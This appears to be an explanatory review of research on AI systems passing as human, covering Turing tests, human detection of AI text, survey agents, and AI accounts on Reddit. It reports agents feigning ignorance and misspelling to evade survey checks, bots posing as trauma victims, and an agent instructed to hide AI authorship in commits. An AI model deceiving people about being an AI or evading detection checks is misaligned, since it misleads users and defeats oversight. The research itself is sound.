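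A critic replying to Jones and Bergen on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the conditions weren't demanding enough for the result to count as passing the Turing test. Critics can point to the short games, the untrained judges and the lack of any reward for correct answers.

Jones and Bergen dealt with the first of these by tripling the time. In a new study, 205 people from Prolific played 396 games of exactly 15 minutes, with a median of 22 messages per game. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which was no longer available. With the same persona, GPT-5 won 89 of 150 games (59%), and Llama won 56%. ELIZA won 17%. Both language models passed again, and GPT-5's lead over the humans was barely significant.

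GPT-5's 59% win rate is well below the 76% that GPT-4.5 had achieved with online participants, but both the model and the length of the game had changed. Llama allows a cleaner comparison because it was in both studies. Its win rate fell from 65% to 56%, a drop that could be due to chance. More time may help judges a little, but even with fifteen minutes they did no better than guessing. The longer study had no condition without the persona, so it can't show whether the extra time would have helped judges identify a model that had to work out for itself how to seem human.

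It is less clear whether more skilled judges would be more accurate. In the five-minute games, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots had a consistent effect on accuracy. But participants reported their own knowledge and chatbot use, and nobody recruited experts or let judges practise with feedback. The students were more accurate than the online participants, both overall and with nearly every strategy. They could ask about campus slang and places to eat lunch, which the model would have had trouble inventing. They still picked GPT-4.5 as the human over their fellow students most of the time.

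Wellyanto and colleagues gave their judges a greater advantage by choosing people who knew the person being imitated. They built a system from ten years of one researcher's messages and had 20 of the researcher's friends and colleagues chat with it and with the real person. A set topic kept the judges from asking about shared memories. Thirteen of the 20 identified the researcher correctly. In seven of ten rounds of a second comparison, judges chose the system over a friend imitating the researcher. With so few rounds, neither result differs reliably from chance. Because the system was imitating a particular person's style, even a clear win would not have shown that writing worse helps an AI pass as human.

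The objection about stakes remains largely unanswered. The students received course credit and the online participants received a fee, and Jones and Bergen acknowledge that rewarding accuracy might make judges more accurate. Rewards might also make the human witnesses more convincing, since they too had little reason to make an effort. Wellyanto and colleagues did pay for correct guesses, but all the players in their games were human.

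Passing as human is in one respect harder in a three-party Turing test than in ordinary online chat, because every judge knows that one of the two partners is a machine and is trying to identify it. Someone chatting with a stranger online usually has no such warning and no human in a second chat to compare the stranger with.

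## How readers judge whether a person wrote a text

Most people who see only a finished text, such as a review or a forum post, are little better than chance at telling whether a person wrote it. A few are about as accurate as the best detectors, and most of the cues they rely on are unrelated to mistakes.

### Readers who work with AI text

For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired nine freelancers to read English non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words and decide whether a person or an AI had written each one. Half of the 300 articles came from American newspapers and magazines. For each one, a model wrote a counterpart with the same title, subtitle and approximate length. The readers had to explain every decision, and nobody told them which ones they got wrong.

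Five of the nine readers often used chatbots for writing or editing. On the first 60 articles, they caught 93% of the AI texts on average and mislabelled about 3% of the human ones. The other four rarely used chatbots, or used them only for other things. They caught 57% of the AI texts but also labelled about half of the human texts as AI, which is little better than guessing. They were nearly as confident as the experienced readers, averaging 4.0 on a five-point scale compared with 4.4.

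One of the first five people Russell and colleagues hired did almost perfectly, so they looked for four more with similar work experience, and all four did well. The experienced readers therefore weren't simply the top scorers from a larger group, but five people are too few to show how common this skill is.

Only these five went on to read the other 240 articles:

| AI articles by | Caught by majority vote | Caught by individual readers |
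|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 87 to 97% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 80 to 100% |
| GPT-4o, then paraphrased | 100% | 87 to 100% |
| o1-pro | 97% | 17 to 100% |
| o1-pro, told to sound human | 100% | 0 to 100% |

The majority misjudged one article in 300, about the same as Pangram. It labelled an article by o1-pro, then a new OpenAI model, as human-written, and it never labelled a human article as AI.

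The last batch was a demanding test, because the readers had helped to make it harder. Russell and colleagues paid them to list the cues they looked for, then gave o1-pro the combined list and told it to avoid them. Four of the five readers still caught at least 87% of the results. They were less sure of themselves, though, and one of them mislabelled 23% of the human articles in that batch. (GPT-4o, using the same list as a guide to detection, caught only 3% of these articles, but *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that models have become much better at the task as their general abilities have grown.)

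The readers mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, especially words that chatbots overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament". They mentioned sentence structure in 36%, including always listing three items, and grammar and punctuation in 25%. Readers also said that a text was bland and predictable, explained too much, or quoted people who all talked the same way. One reader looked at names, which were a useful cue because about two-thirds of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude included someone called Emily or Sarah. Misspelling a few words would leave nearly all of these cues in place.

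A casual style misled one of the five readers. This reader identified 17% of o1-pro's ordinary articles as AI-written, and none of the articles it wrote to sound human. The reader had come to treat contractions, slang and words like "just" and "actually" as signs of a human writer. They mentioned formality in 83% of their explanations for the last batch, and in none for the second and third batches. The other four readers used different cues, so the majority vote was still right.

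All the human articles were professional, proofread work, and the AI articles had to resemble them, so the study doesn't show how well these readers would judge hurried comments. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that short informal texts are harder. Its 19 readers, all researchers or students with experience of AI text, averaged 87.6% accuracy in their native languages, usually choosing between a human text and an AI text side by side. But the one person who judged single tweets in Arabic dialects was right only 50.1% of the time, and recognised 15% of GPT-4o's tweets in Levantine Arabic. One reader's results can't show whether the length, the dialect or the lack of a second text caused the difficulty.

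Those readers, too, relied on more than correctness. Human texts contained more names, dates, figures and local cultural detail, and varied more in length and structure. When the researchers described these differences to the models, the new texts at least partly closed the gap in over half of cases, but cultural detail and variety remained difficult.

### Everyone else

People without this experience generally do about as badly as Russell and colleagues' other four readers. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), participants rated whether a person or a machine had written pieces of news, and gave both kinds almost identical ratings. Text from models with 7 billion parameters, which are far smaller than the leading chatbots, passed as human as easily as GPT-4o's. Accuracy rose over the first 15 to 20 pieces but fell after about 30, when people seemed to tire and increasingly chose "fake". Professional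 experience with similar texts may not help much. In one study covered by the systematic review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic excerpts and 64% of human ones.

Training in writing may make people more sensitive to AI prose. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), readers chose between excerpts written by people and by AI. Readers with graduate training in creative writing were less likely to choose text by prompted models if the AI detector Pangram gave it a high AI score. Other college-educated readers showed no such aversion. Both groups were judging style and quality, though, so the study doesn't show that either could tell whether a person or an AI wrote an excerpt.

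All of these figures except the last come from people who knew they were looking for AI. Ordinary readers have less reason to be suspicious. In an experiment described by two of its researchers on a University of Michigan website, people read personal messages and gave their impression of the sender. Readers told nothing about the author judged the sender as favourably as those told that a person wrote the message, while those who knew that an AI wrote it thought the sender lazy or insincere. An agent may therefore not need to write worse to pass as human with ordinary readers.

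### Unreliable rules of thumb

Readers who guess badly may still follow a pattern. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) showed this in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, which reports six experiments with 4,600 people, using models from before ChatGPT. Participants read descriptions written by people or models for job applications, dating sites and Airbnb profiles. They correctly judged whether a person had written the text 50 to 52% of the time, and paying them for accuracy made almost no difference. Yet they agreed with one another slightly more than they would have by chance, so they must have shared some mistaken ideas.

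Jakesch and colleagues compared the features of texts that participants judged to be AI-written with the features of texts that actually were. Participants associated family topics and the word "I" with human authors, although the models used them just as much. Participants also took repetition and nonsense as signs of AI, which was correct. They would have been right about 59% of the time if they had used only those two cues, but their other rules cancelled out the benefit.

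Participants also misjudged grammatical errors. Descriptions with grammatical problems were 15% less likely to be written by an AI, but participants were 5% more likely to say an AI wrote them. At that time, a model that added mistakes to its text would probably have seemed slightly less human.

To exploit the readers' rules, the researchers then trained programs to predict which descriptions people would judge to be human, and used these programs to choose among AI texts. New participants judged 65.7% of the chosen texts to be human, compared with 51.7% of the texts that people had written. The chosen texts succeeded because they matched what readers expected of a person, which didn't require bad writing.

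Some readers now take errors as a sign that a person wrote the text. In *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024), 25 people considered whether a person or an AI had written deceptive text messages aimed at them. Six mentioned grammar or spelling, and most of them expected an AI to make no mistakes and a person to make some. But the inexperienced readers in Russell and colleagues' study still thought people were more likely than AI to write grammatical sentences. A deliberate error can therefore help or hurt an AI's attempt to pass as human, depending on the reader.

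### Learning from feedback

Readers can correct some of these beliefs if someone tells them when they are wrong. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed pairs of passages, each about 100 words long, to 254 native Czech speakers. In each pair, a person had written one passage and GPT-4o had written the other as a continuation of the same source. Participants judged 17 pairs. About half saw the right answer after each pair, and the rest saw the answers only at the end.

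Readers who got immediate feedback were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the others. Their odds of being right rose by about 5% with each pair, while the other group did not improve. Feedback also made readers' confidence more realistic. Without it, they were wrong more than half the time when they felt most certain.

Participants erred partly because they assumed the more readable passage was human. They found the human passage more readable in only about 30% of pairs, so this assumption usually misled them. The feedback group relied on it less.

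Before the test, all participants rated their agreement with nine statements about AI, including that it produces grammatically correct texts. In the group without feedback, each extra point of agreement with that statement, on a seven-point scale, was associated with 26% higher odds of a correct answer. The feedback group showed no such relationship, perhaps because they could learn from the examples what GPT-4o's writing was like. Milička and colleagues urge caution because the other statements showed no consistent pattern. With nine statements and two groups, we would expect about one significant result by chance, although this one was stronger than chance usually produces.

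If believing that AI writes correctly does help readers, it is because GPT-4o's passages were mostly correct. An AI that makes mistakes on purpose could mislead readers who have learned this belief. Milička and colleagues describe an earlier study of teachers in which this may have happened. Experienced teachers did slightly better than novices at recognising AI among good student essays, but they couldn't recognise it among weak ones. The explanation offered was that they didn't realise an AI might write below its ability.

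Feedback had not helped the participants in Jakesch and colleagues' study, who received it and were right 51.2% of the time. They saw one text at a time, whereas the Czech readers could compare a labelled human passage with a labelled AI one. The studies also used different AI models, so it isn't clear which difference allowed the Czech readers to learn.

The Czech study also found that people who used AI often were no better at recognising it, which seems to contradict Russell and colleagues. But Milička and colleagues asked only how often people used language models, and someone who asks a chatbot for recipes every day may never look closely at its prose. The five successful freelancers in Russell and colleagues' study used the models specifically to write and edit, and they also had whole articles to read.

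### Typing errors and corrections

Several experiments have tested typing errors more directly by giving people the same chat with and without them. In the earliest, *I Believe in a Thing Called Bot* (Westerman, Cross and Lindmark, 2018), a researcher posed as a chatbot and sent prepared answers to participants' questions. The supposed chatbot seemed less human to participants when its answers contained typing errors.

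Bührke, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Making Mistakes Human?*, expected the opposite. They built a chatbot for renting electric bikes and had it make typing errors such as "Heloo". The 228 participants used either a plain version or a friendlier one called Laura, with or without errors. Errors lowered Laura's average humanness score from 6.50 to 5.76. The plain version's score fell from 4.33 to 3.85, a drop that could be due to chance. Participants blamed the developers for the errors, and some called them unprofessional. But Laura had introduced itself as a chatbot, so participants had no reason to take the errors as evidence that a person was typing.

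Bluvstein, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfectly Human*, left the agent's identity open and tested whether correcting an error matters. Their chatbot asked 518 people a series of personal questions. In one version it made two typing errors and corrected each in a follow-up message, for example by sending "*help" after "helo". In another it made the same errors and carried on, and in a third it made none. Participants then rated how human it seemed on a scale from 1 to 7:

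| Version | Average rating |
|---|---|
| No errors | 3.45 |
| Errors left uncorrected | 3.50 |
| Errors corrected | 4.07 |

The errors made no difference by themselves, but correcting them did. Bluvstein and colleagues argue that a correction suggests a mind that is paying attention and cares what others think of it. In the uncorrected version, 38% of participants couldn't say afterwards what the error had been, compared with 15% in the corrected one. Corrections might therefore have worked simply by making people notice the errors, but the results stayed the same when the researchers left out the participants who couldn't identify them.

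Corrected errors also made an agent seem more human when a real person was typing, and even when participants knew that the agent was a chatbot. The rating rose less when they knew, from 2.53 to 3.25, than when they had not been told what the agent was, from 3.14 to 4.97. The largest difference came from a screenshot of a greeting in which the agent misspelled "else" and then corrected it. People rated it 5.15, compared with 2.73 for the same greeting without the error.

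The screenshot suggests that a correction can influence someone who only reads the conversation afterwards. But most reviews, emails and forum posts show no corrections, because people fix their mistakes before sending. A writer who wanted the same benefit there would have to leave the error in, and none of these experiments found that an uncorrected error helps.

That finding may be out of date. The first two experiments took place before ChatGPT, when people expected chatbots to be clumsy, and Bluvstein and colleagues used a simple scripted program. Readers who now expect polish from an AI might interpret an uncorrected error differently, as the judges in the 2026 Finnish Turing test did with colloquial language. None of these studies tested this by showing current readers the same finished text by a current model with and without errors.

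### Writers who expect suspicion

Some people already write as though errors prove they are human. An entrepreneur interviewed by Alabama Public Radio (2025) dislikes bad grammar but types "I" in lower case to make her emails seem more human. In the same report, a graduate student described people asking AI assistants to write less perfectly. Vermes reports in *People Are Loading Their Writing With Typos to Prove They’re Not AI* that small errors have become a mark of authenticity.

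Nicole Ellison, who studies online communication at the University of Michigan, says in Hindi's *In an age of AI, do typos signal authenticity?* (2026) that a typo may show that the writer cares, "because you took the time to write it yourself". Ellison's earlier research found that people took typos as a bad sign, for instance in online dating, according to Hindi's *Does a typo prove you're human?* (2026). If people now add typos to AI drafts, or have the AI add them, a typo no longer shows that anyone took the time to write the text.

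In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) tested whether people write more human-looking text when they expect to be suspected of using AI. Twenty-one people wrote short opinion pieces about remote work and could use a chatbot to help. Twelve of them had read a notice that an AI detection tool would analyse their work. Then 251 judges made 1,999 comparisons between a warned writer's piece and an unwarned writer's piece, each time choosing the one "written by a human". They chose the warned writer's piece 54.13% of the time.

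The judges didn't know that both writers had access to AI, and most writers in both groups had pasted in much of the chatbot's text. The warned writers spent about two minutes longer on each piece and exchanged more messages with the chatbot. Yet Tabach found no clear difference between the groups in vocabulary, sentence length, contractions or any other feature he measured. The warned writers may have made changes that these measures didn't capture, but we can't tell from the study what they were or whether they made the writing worse.

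The effect is also uncertain. Tabach's significance test treats the 1,999 comparisons as independent, but they all involve the same 41 pieces. With so few writers, one or two people with a naturally personal style could change the result. The judges' clearest preference was for a warned writer who never used the chatbot, whose two pieces they chose 72% and 76% of the time. Without those two pieces, the warned writers' share drops to 52.1%, which could be chance even if every comparison were independent.

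## Agents posing as people in surveys and on forums

An agent posing as a person in an online survey has to write believably, give consistent answers, and work out what the person it is imitating wouldn't know. Survey companies pay respondents, which gives the agent's operator a reason to try.

*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025), published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, describes an AI agent that Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built to answer surveys as a person would. Before each survey, the agent received the profile of an invented American, including age, race, education, income and home state. It kept a record of its answers to keep later ones consistent. When posing as an 88-year-old grandmother, for example, it reported having children but spending no time at their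 sports events, because they had grown up. The disguise came from the instructions, which told the model to answer as this person would and to show human limitations.

### What the 99.8% measures

Westwood's best-known result comes from attention checks, which survey researchers use to catch people who click through without reading. A typical check tells the respondent to choose "strongly agree". Westwood gave the agent 20 such checks, 300 times each, with a new profile every time. The agent failed 10 of the 6,000 trials, all on the same two checks, for a pass rate of 99.8%.

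Euronews (2025) reported that the tool fooled 99.8% of systems in more than 43,000 tests, which mixes up two figures. The 99.8% is a share of answers, not of survey systems. Westwood evaluated 43,800 answers in the whole study, but these covered 139 questions, most of which weren't attention checks. The published abstract, reprinted in the District of Columbia Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), also gives a figure of 6,000 trials.

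An agent passes an attention check by doing well, so this result is weak evidence about whether it can pass as human by doing worse. The agent almost never slipped, which may even make it stand out from typical human respondents. *Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026) reports that when the survey company Prolific tried a few attention checks of its own, only 86% of its human participants passed, though the questions were different from those the agent answered.

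Westwood also designed the agent to pause as if reading, move the mouse as a person would, and make and correct typing errors. To save time, Westwood left these behaviours out of the 6,000 main trials and had the model produce its answers directly, so the trials didn't test whether the typing would convince a company that records keystrokes. Westwood did show that the complete agent could fill in real survey pages, including some with a badge for reCAPTCHA, Google's automated test for bots.

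### Questions that most people can't answer

A "reverse shibboleth" is a question that a machine can answer and most people can't. Westwood asked the agent to write code in Fortran, an old programming language, translate a text into Mandarin, and solve a calculus problem. An agent that does its best on these questions gives itself away, so it has to feign ignorance to pass as human. Turing's interrogator posed arithmetic problems for the same reason. *Survey-taking AI tools surpass human abilities* (Panizza, Kyrychenko and Roozenbeek, 2026) recommends this general approach of exploiting the limits of human reasoning rather than the weaknesses of AI.

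Westwood's agent declined 97.7% of these tasks. It never attempted the Fortran code or recited the Constitution, and it declined the calculus problem 88.3% of the time. It made its few attempts mostly when using profiles with postgraduate degrees. It also varied the wording of its refusals.

The agent could also feign partial ignorance. When Westwood asked it for the capitals of all 50 states, it got 95.5% right when posing as someone with a postgraduate degree and 30.0% when posing as someone who hadn't finished high school. It correctly named the capital of its supposed home state 90.7% of the time, compared with 74.8% for capitals overall. Its scores varied with education and home state as real people's would, but Westwood considers the 74.8% overall score unrealistically high for ordinary Americans.

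The agent adjusted its writing in a similar way. It misspelled words more than three times as often when posing as people with the least education as when posing as people with a college degree. As one of the least educated, it supported climate regulation "so kids dont get sick from polution", while as a postgraduate it wrote that strict regulations "are necessary to protect public health and the environment". Claude overdid the misspellings when it imitated weak students' essays. We don't know whether this agent did too, because Westwood had no human answers for comparison.

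The 97.7% result on reverse shibboleths is weaker in one respect than the attention-check result. Westwood developed the agent's instructions by trying them on the reverse shibboleths and the open-ended questions, then kept them fixed for everything else, so the attention checks were new to the agent.

Refusing nearly every time may also look strange. In *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution*, the Prolific researcher Andrew Gordon counts the uniform refusals as a sign of automation, along with the high score on state capitals. Among 300 real people, a few would probably know the opening of the Constitution, and others would look it up. The agent also showed suspiciously little appetite for chaos on a questionnaire that measures it, averaging 1.14 on a scale from 1 to 7 and never endorsing two of the statements. Westwood suspects that the model's safety training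 was partly responsible. The agent was better at seeming uneducated than at seeming unpleasant, much like the replies on social media that stood out for their lack of hostility.

Two later studies tried reverse shibboleths on other agents and reached opposite conclusions. Gordon compared seven methods of telling agents from people, and reverse shibboleths came last, with 58% accuracy, when guessing would give about 50%. People gave the expected "I don't know" 68.8% of the time. Three of the five agents gave this answer more often than people did: Claude 73.9% of the time, an agent from the search company Perplexity 78.3%, and an agent that Prolific had built to avoid detection 87.5%. The other two, from OpenAI and Google, must usually have answered the questions, because the method still caught 47% of agents overall.

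Gordon thinks the agents said "I don't know" because developers train models to express uncertainty. But all five agents had instructions to complete the survey as a human would, so they may have been feigning ignorance. The agent that Prolific designed for evasion said it most often, which fits the second explanation better.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, found that a reverse shibboleth in several parts was the second most effective of 12 tests. Fewer than 2% of people failed it, while more than 40% of ready-made commercial agents did, even though the agents' instructions warned them not to reveal superhuman abilities. Telling an agent to hide its abilities evidently doesn't always make it recognise the questions it should pretend it can't answer. The difference from Gordon's result may be largely due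 to the human participants. Zhang and colleagues had 211 people take the survey in person, with research assistants present, whereas Gordon's participants were online, where they could look up an answer and so fail a test meant to catch machines. The questions also differed.

### Prolific's check and Westwood's answer

Prolific's own method looks for signs that a program is operating the survey page, so it doesn't depend on what a respondent writes. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), Gordon and colleagues tested it on 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people, and it classified all of them correctly. If this result holds up, misspellings and feigned ignorance won't help an agent pass as human on a platform that runs the check.

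These results are less conclusive than they look, because the 125 AI surveys came from only five agents, each of which took the survey 25 times, and Prolific itself had built the agent designed to evade detection. None of the 124 people was wrongly flagged, but that is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 2.4%.

Gordon and colleagues then used the check on real survey responses. It flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from most suppliers, but about 16% of 400 from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online jobs. Retraction Watch describes the suppliers as 13 companies, but the study itself, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, refers in its abstract to 13 conditions on 10 platforms and puts the rate on MTurk at 11 to 16%.

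Gordon doesn't think even the flagged responses came from language models. They were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, like responses from the simple scripted bots that have troubled surveys for decades. When the researchers had three AI chatbots take the same survey, the chatbots outperformed people on nearly every measure of quality. This reasoning assumes that an agent answers as well as it can, but one told to imitate a bored, careless respondent could also give inconsistent answers. Gordon's explanation is still more likely because MTurk has a long history of scripted bots.

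Westwood told Retraction Watch that he had declined an invitation to collaborate on the study. He objected that Prolific has a financial stake in the outcome, and that outside researchers cannot verify the claims because they have no access to the tool. Two of the study's authors work for Prolific and a third used to advise it. The others said the company had not paid them.

Prolific sells access to human respondents, and its chief executive writes in *The AI agent debate in online research* (Bradley, 2026) that customers get back twice the cost of any response in which an agent is found. This guarantee gives Prolific a financial reason to make its check for agents work, but also to report that agents are rare. Customers can use the check in their own surveys, but that doesn't let them see how it works or measure what it misses.

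Westwood's agent is also only partly open. He published the code that generates and analyses its answers but, to prevent misuse, withheld the part that enters them into a survey. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object in *Reply to Westwood* that this prevents anyone from testing the central claims independently. The journal rejected their reply, which Gordon co-wrote. Their objection is too broad, since others can rerun the attention checks, but it applies to the imitation of typing and mouse movements. Gordon has publicly invited Westwood to run the agent against Prolific's checks. Such a trial would settle more than further argument about either side's motives, but none seems to have been published.

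### An outside test

The study by Zhang and colleagues, published in October 2026, is the best independent evidence so far. It didn't use Prolific's check. The researchers kept the five of their 12 tests that caught many agents and few people, and counted anyone who failed at least one as a possible AI. The most effective test recorded how respondents typed, and flagged typing that was unusually fast or even, or that involved suspicious pasting. The table shows the results for four of the seven platforms:

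| Respondents | Failed the typing test | Failed any of the five tests |
|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Qualtrics panel | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| MTurk | 37.0% | 41.0% |
| Commercial agents working alone | 100% | 100% |
| Six expert-built agents, without knowledge of the tests | 100% | 100% |
| One expert-built agent, with full knowledge of the tests | 0% | 0% (four tests) |

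Zhang and colleagues also gave the commercial agents an extended version of Westwood's instructions. The typing test alone still caught every agent that worked without human help, however well it adjusted its spelling or feigned ignorance, because the test checks how text is entered.

Only one agent avoided detection. Its designer knew every test and could practise on the survey. The agent took an average of 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. Westwood had put the cost of completing a typical survey at about five cents, which would make fraud very profitable, but the agent in those trials didn't have to pass a typing test. Costs may fall, and someone who wants to influence a poll may not care about making a profit. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 false respondents could have changed which candidate was ahead in each of seven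 national polls before the 2024 presidential election.

### What is possible and what is common

The platforms' failure rates don't measure how many agents use them. Zhang and colleagues point out that people who look up answers or paste in text may fail too, and Prolific's 6.0% isn't reliably different from the 2.4% for people tested in person. But an agent as good as the one that escaped detection wouldn't show up in these rates. The researchers consider such agents unlikely because of the cost.

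Rothschild and colleagues distinguish among people who use AI to help with their answers, agents that complete a survey by themselves, and agents that also hold an account on a survey platform and keep using it undetected. Westwood showed that an agent can complete a survey, but didn't test it on a platform that checks identities and keeps records of each participant. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, Leib Litman, a co-founder of CloudResearch, compares completing a survey to taking money from a piggy bank, and getting through such a platform to taking it from a bank vault. Litman's company sells access to respondents, so he has an interest in these platforms being seen as secure.

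People who get help from AI seem to be much more common than agents acting alone. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45% of participants from Prolific tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. Some of them may not have used a chatbot, but 45% is far above any estimate of the share of autonomous agents on Prolific.

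Researchers have also mistaken people for machines. In *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026) suspected several of 39 Prolific participants of being bots because the statistical pattern of their reaction times resembled simulated data. In a later paper, *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, they accepted a critic's demonstration that these patterns couldn't establish that bots were present.

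People with poor English have also been mistaken for bots. Litman and colleagues studied MTurk respondents whose poor answers had led others to suspect bots. When shown pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English, 96% of the respondents used the Indian name, such as "brinjal" for an eggplant. Video interviews confirmed that the accounts were run by people, often people who spoke little English and wanted to earn money. Westwood told the Association for Psychological Science that people rushing for payment are probably still the most common source of fraud.

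An agent can benefit only so much from writing worse in a survey, because many researchers associate poor answers with bots and discard them even when a person wrote them. To pass as human, the agent has to answer carefully enough to pass the quality checks but still fail the reverse shibboleths, which are questions that a model can answer and most people can't. It can make only as many errors as would be plausible for the person it claims to be.

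### Undisclosed accounts on Reddit

Forum users don't set attention checks, and few watch for machines. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments, without telling the users, on r/changemyview, a section of Reddit where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. In *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers say they wanted to study how persuasive language models are because experts had warned that malicious actors could use them to manipulate public opinion. Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, notes that the researchers reviewed the comments before posting them, so these accounts weren't fully autonomous agents.

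Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) describes one account that posed as a rape victim, another as a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a third as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The moderators' statement, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, also lists one that posed as a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* mentions one that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter.

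Users on this forum award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the AI accounts received 137 deltas for 1,783 comments. No user flagged the accounts during the four-month experiment, according to Dataconomy, though some may have had suspicions they didn't share.

Reddit's automated spam filters eventually "shadowbanned" 21 of the 34 accounts, hiding their posts without telling the account holder, according to Administrata's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, a repost of 404 Media's report. The bans show that an account can seem normal to the people who reply to it and still trigger the platform's filters. Reddit may not have recognised the writing as AI, since spam filters can act on many things besides the text.

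*How Far Did They Go?* (2026) reports that the researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and that the moderators told the forum on 26 April. The information scientist Casey Fiesler called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen", according to Retraction Watch. The moderators also complained that the researchers had switched from the kind of argument their ethics commission had approved to personalised arguments without first consulting the university.

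In an email quoted in eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*, the researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments but said the subject was important enough to justify it. Reddit suspended the accounts, and its chief lawyer said the company was considering legal action. The university opened an investigation and announced that the experiment's results would not be published, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

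### Style or invented biography

The Zurich researchers compared three kinds of AI comment. Some were generic, some followed the forum's own way of arguing, and some were tailored to the person who had posted the opinion. Dataconomy reports that all three persuaded people three to six times as often as human comments did. The tailored comments did best, with a success rate of 18%, while those that followed the forum's style did somewhat less well. (These rates must leave out some of the comments, because 137 deltas for 1,783 comments is under 8%.)

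Nobody flagged any of the three kinds of comment, including the generic ones, so imitating the style of the forum's regulars seems to have been unnecessary for passing there. The comparison is indirect, though, because the researchers measured how often comments persuaded people, not how human they seemed. Whether a comment persuades a reader doesn't show whether the reader believes a person wrote it.

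Invented biographies more plausibly explain why the comments passed, at least for those that included one. In the comment that the moderators quote, a man describes being abused at 15 by an older woman. The comment has an incomplete sentence and a comma splice, but no misspellings or feigned ignorance. The man claims to know from experience something that others don't. Few readers would ask whether a machine wrote such a story. Doubting it aloud would seem cruel, and readers couldn't check it.

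Even so, the experiment didn't test this, because the researchers didn't compare the same arguments with and without a life story. *How Far Did They Go?*, which analyses 1,532 of the comments, notes that few studies isolate how AI agents use identity to gain authority in live discussions. The generic comments may have passed as human because, in 2024 and early 2025, the forum's users weren't expecting machines and were used to long, tidy arguments from strangers.

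## Whether models hide being AI without being told to

Researchers set up the survey agents and the Reddit accounts to pose as people, so those cases don't show what a model does when nobody asks it to hide being an AI. A model could hide it in several ways. An agent on the cooking forum could answer the question about rice without mentioning that it is an AI. If another user asked whether it was a bot, it could reply, "no, i just cook a lot". Or it could drop its capitals and claim not to know how long rice keeps, so that nobody thinks to ask. The agent writes worse to pass as human only in the last case, and a model that keeps quiet about being an AI, or even lies about it, may never do that.

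An operator can order a model to conceal that it is an AI, or can give it a role, such as a bank's customer service representative, without saying what to do if someone asks whether it is an AI. Studies of unprompted hiding mostly use roles of this second kind. A model that passes itself off as a person in these studies does so without being ordered to, though the role may have encouraged it.

### Silence in public code

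At the end of March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its coding agent. According to Kilo's *Claude Code Source Leak*, the company confirmed the leak and blamed human error. The feature that attracted the most attention was Undercover Mode, which applied when the agent contributed to public repositories, online collections of code that anyone can read. Programmers who change such code attach a commit message, a short note describing the change.

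The instructions, copied in *source dump of claude code*, were only for Anthropic's own staff. The feature turned on automatically unless the software recognised the repository as internal to the company. The agent had to leave out model code names, unreleased version numbers, internal project names, "any mention that you are an AI" and any line crediting it as an author. It also had to write its messages "as a human developer would".

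Kilo, which makes a rival coding tool, reports that critics on the programmers' forum Hacker News saw this as an AI impersonating human developers in other people's projects, while others thought the instructions were mostly meant to keep Anthropic's internal names out of public records. *Inside Claude Code* is closer to the second reading. It suggests that the feature let Anthropic test unannounced models and work with unannounced partners without revealing either.

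The file mostly supports the reading that its rules were meant to protect internal information. A comment at the top states that purpose, and most of the forbidden items are internal names. A line crediting the agent can also name the model, which might not be public yet. But the ban on mentioning AI goes further than secrecy requires, since "written with help from an AI" reveals no code name. Perhaps a blanket ban was easier for the agent to follow. Whatever the motive, people who reviewed the code could not learn from the message that an AI had written it.

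The operator told Claude to stay silent about being an AI, so this case doesn't show what Claude would do unasked. The file suggests that the agent normally credited itself, because the feature had to strip out lines such as "Generated with Claude Code". The operator also didn't tell Claude to write worse. One of the recommended messages is "Fix race condition in file watcher initialization", which is terse, correct and technical.

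### Roles that crowd out the truth

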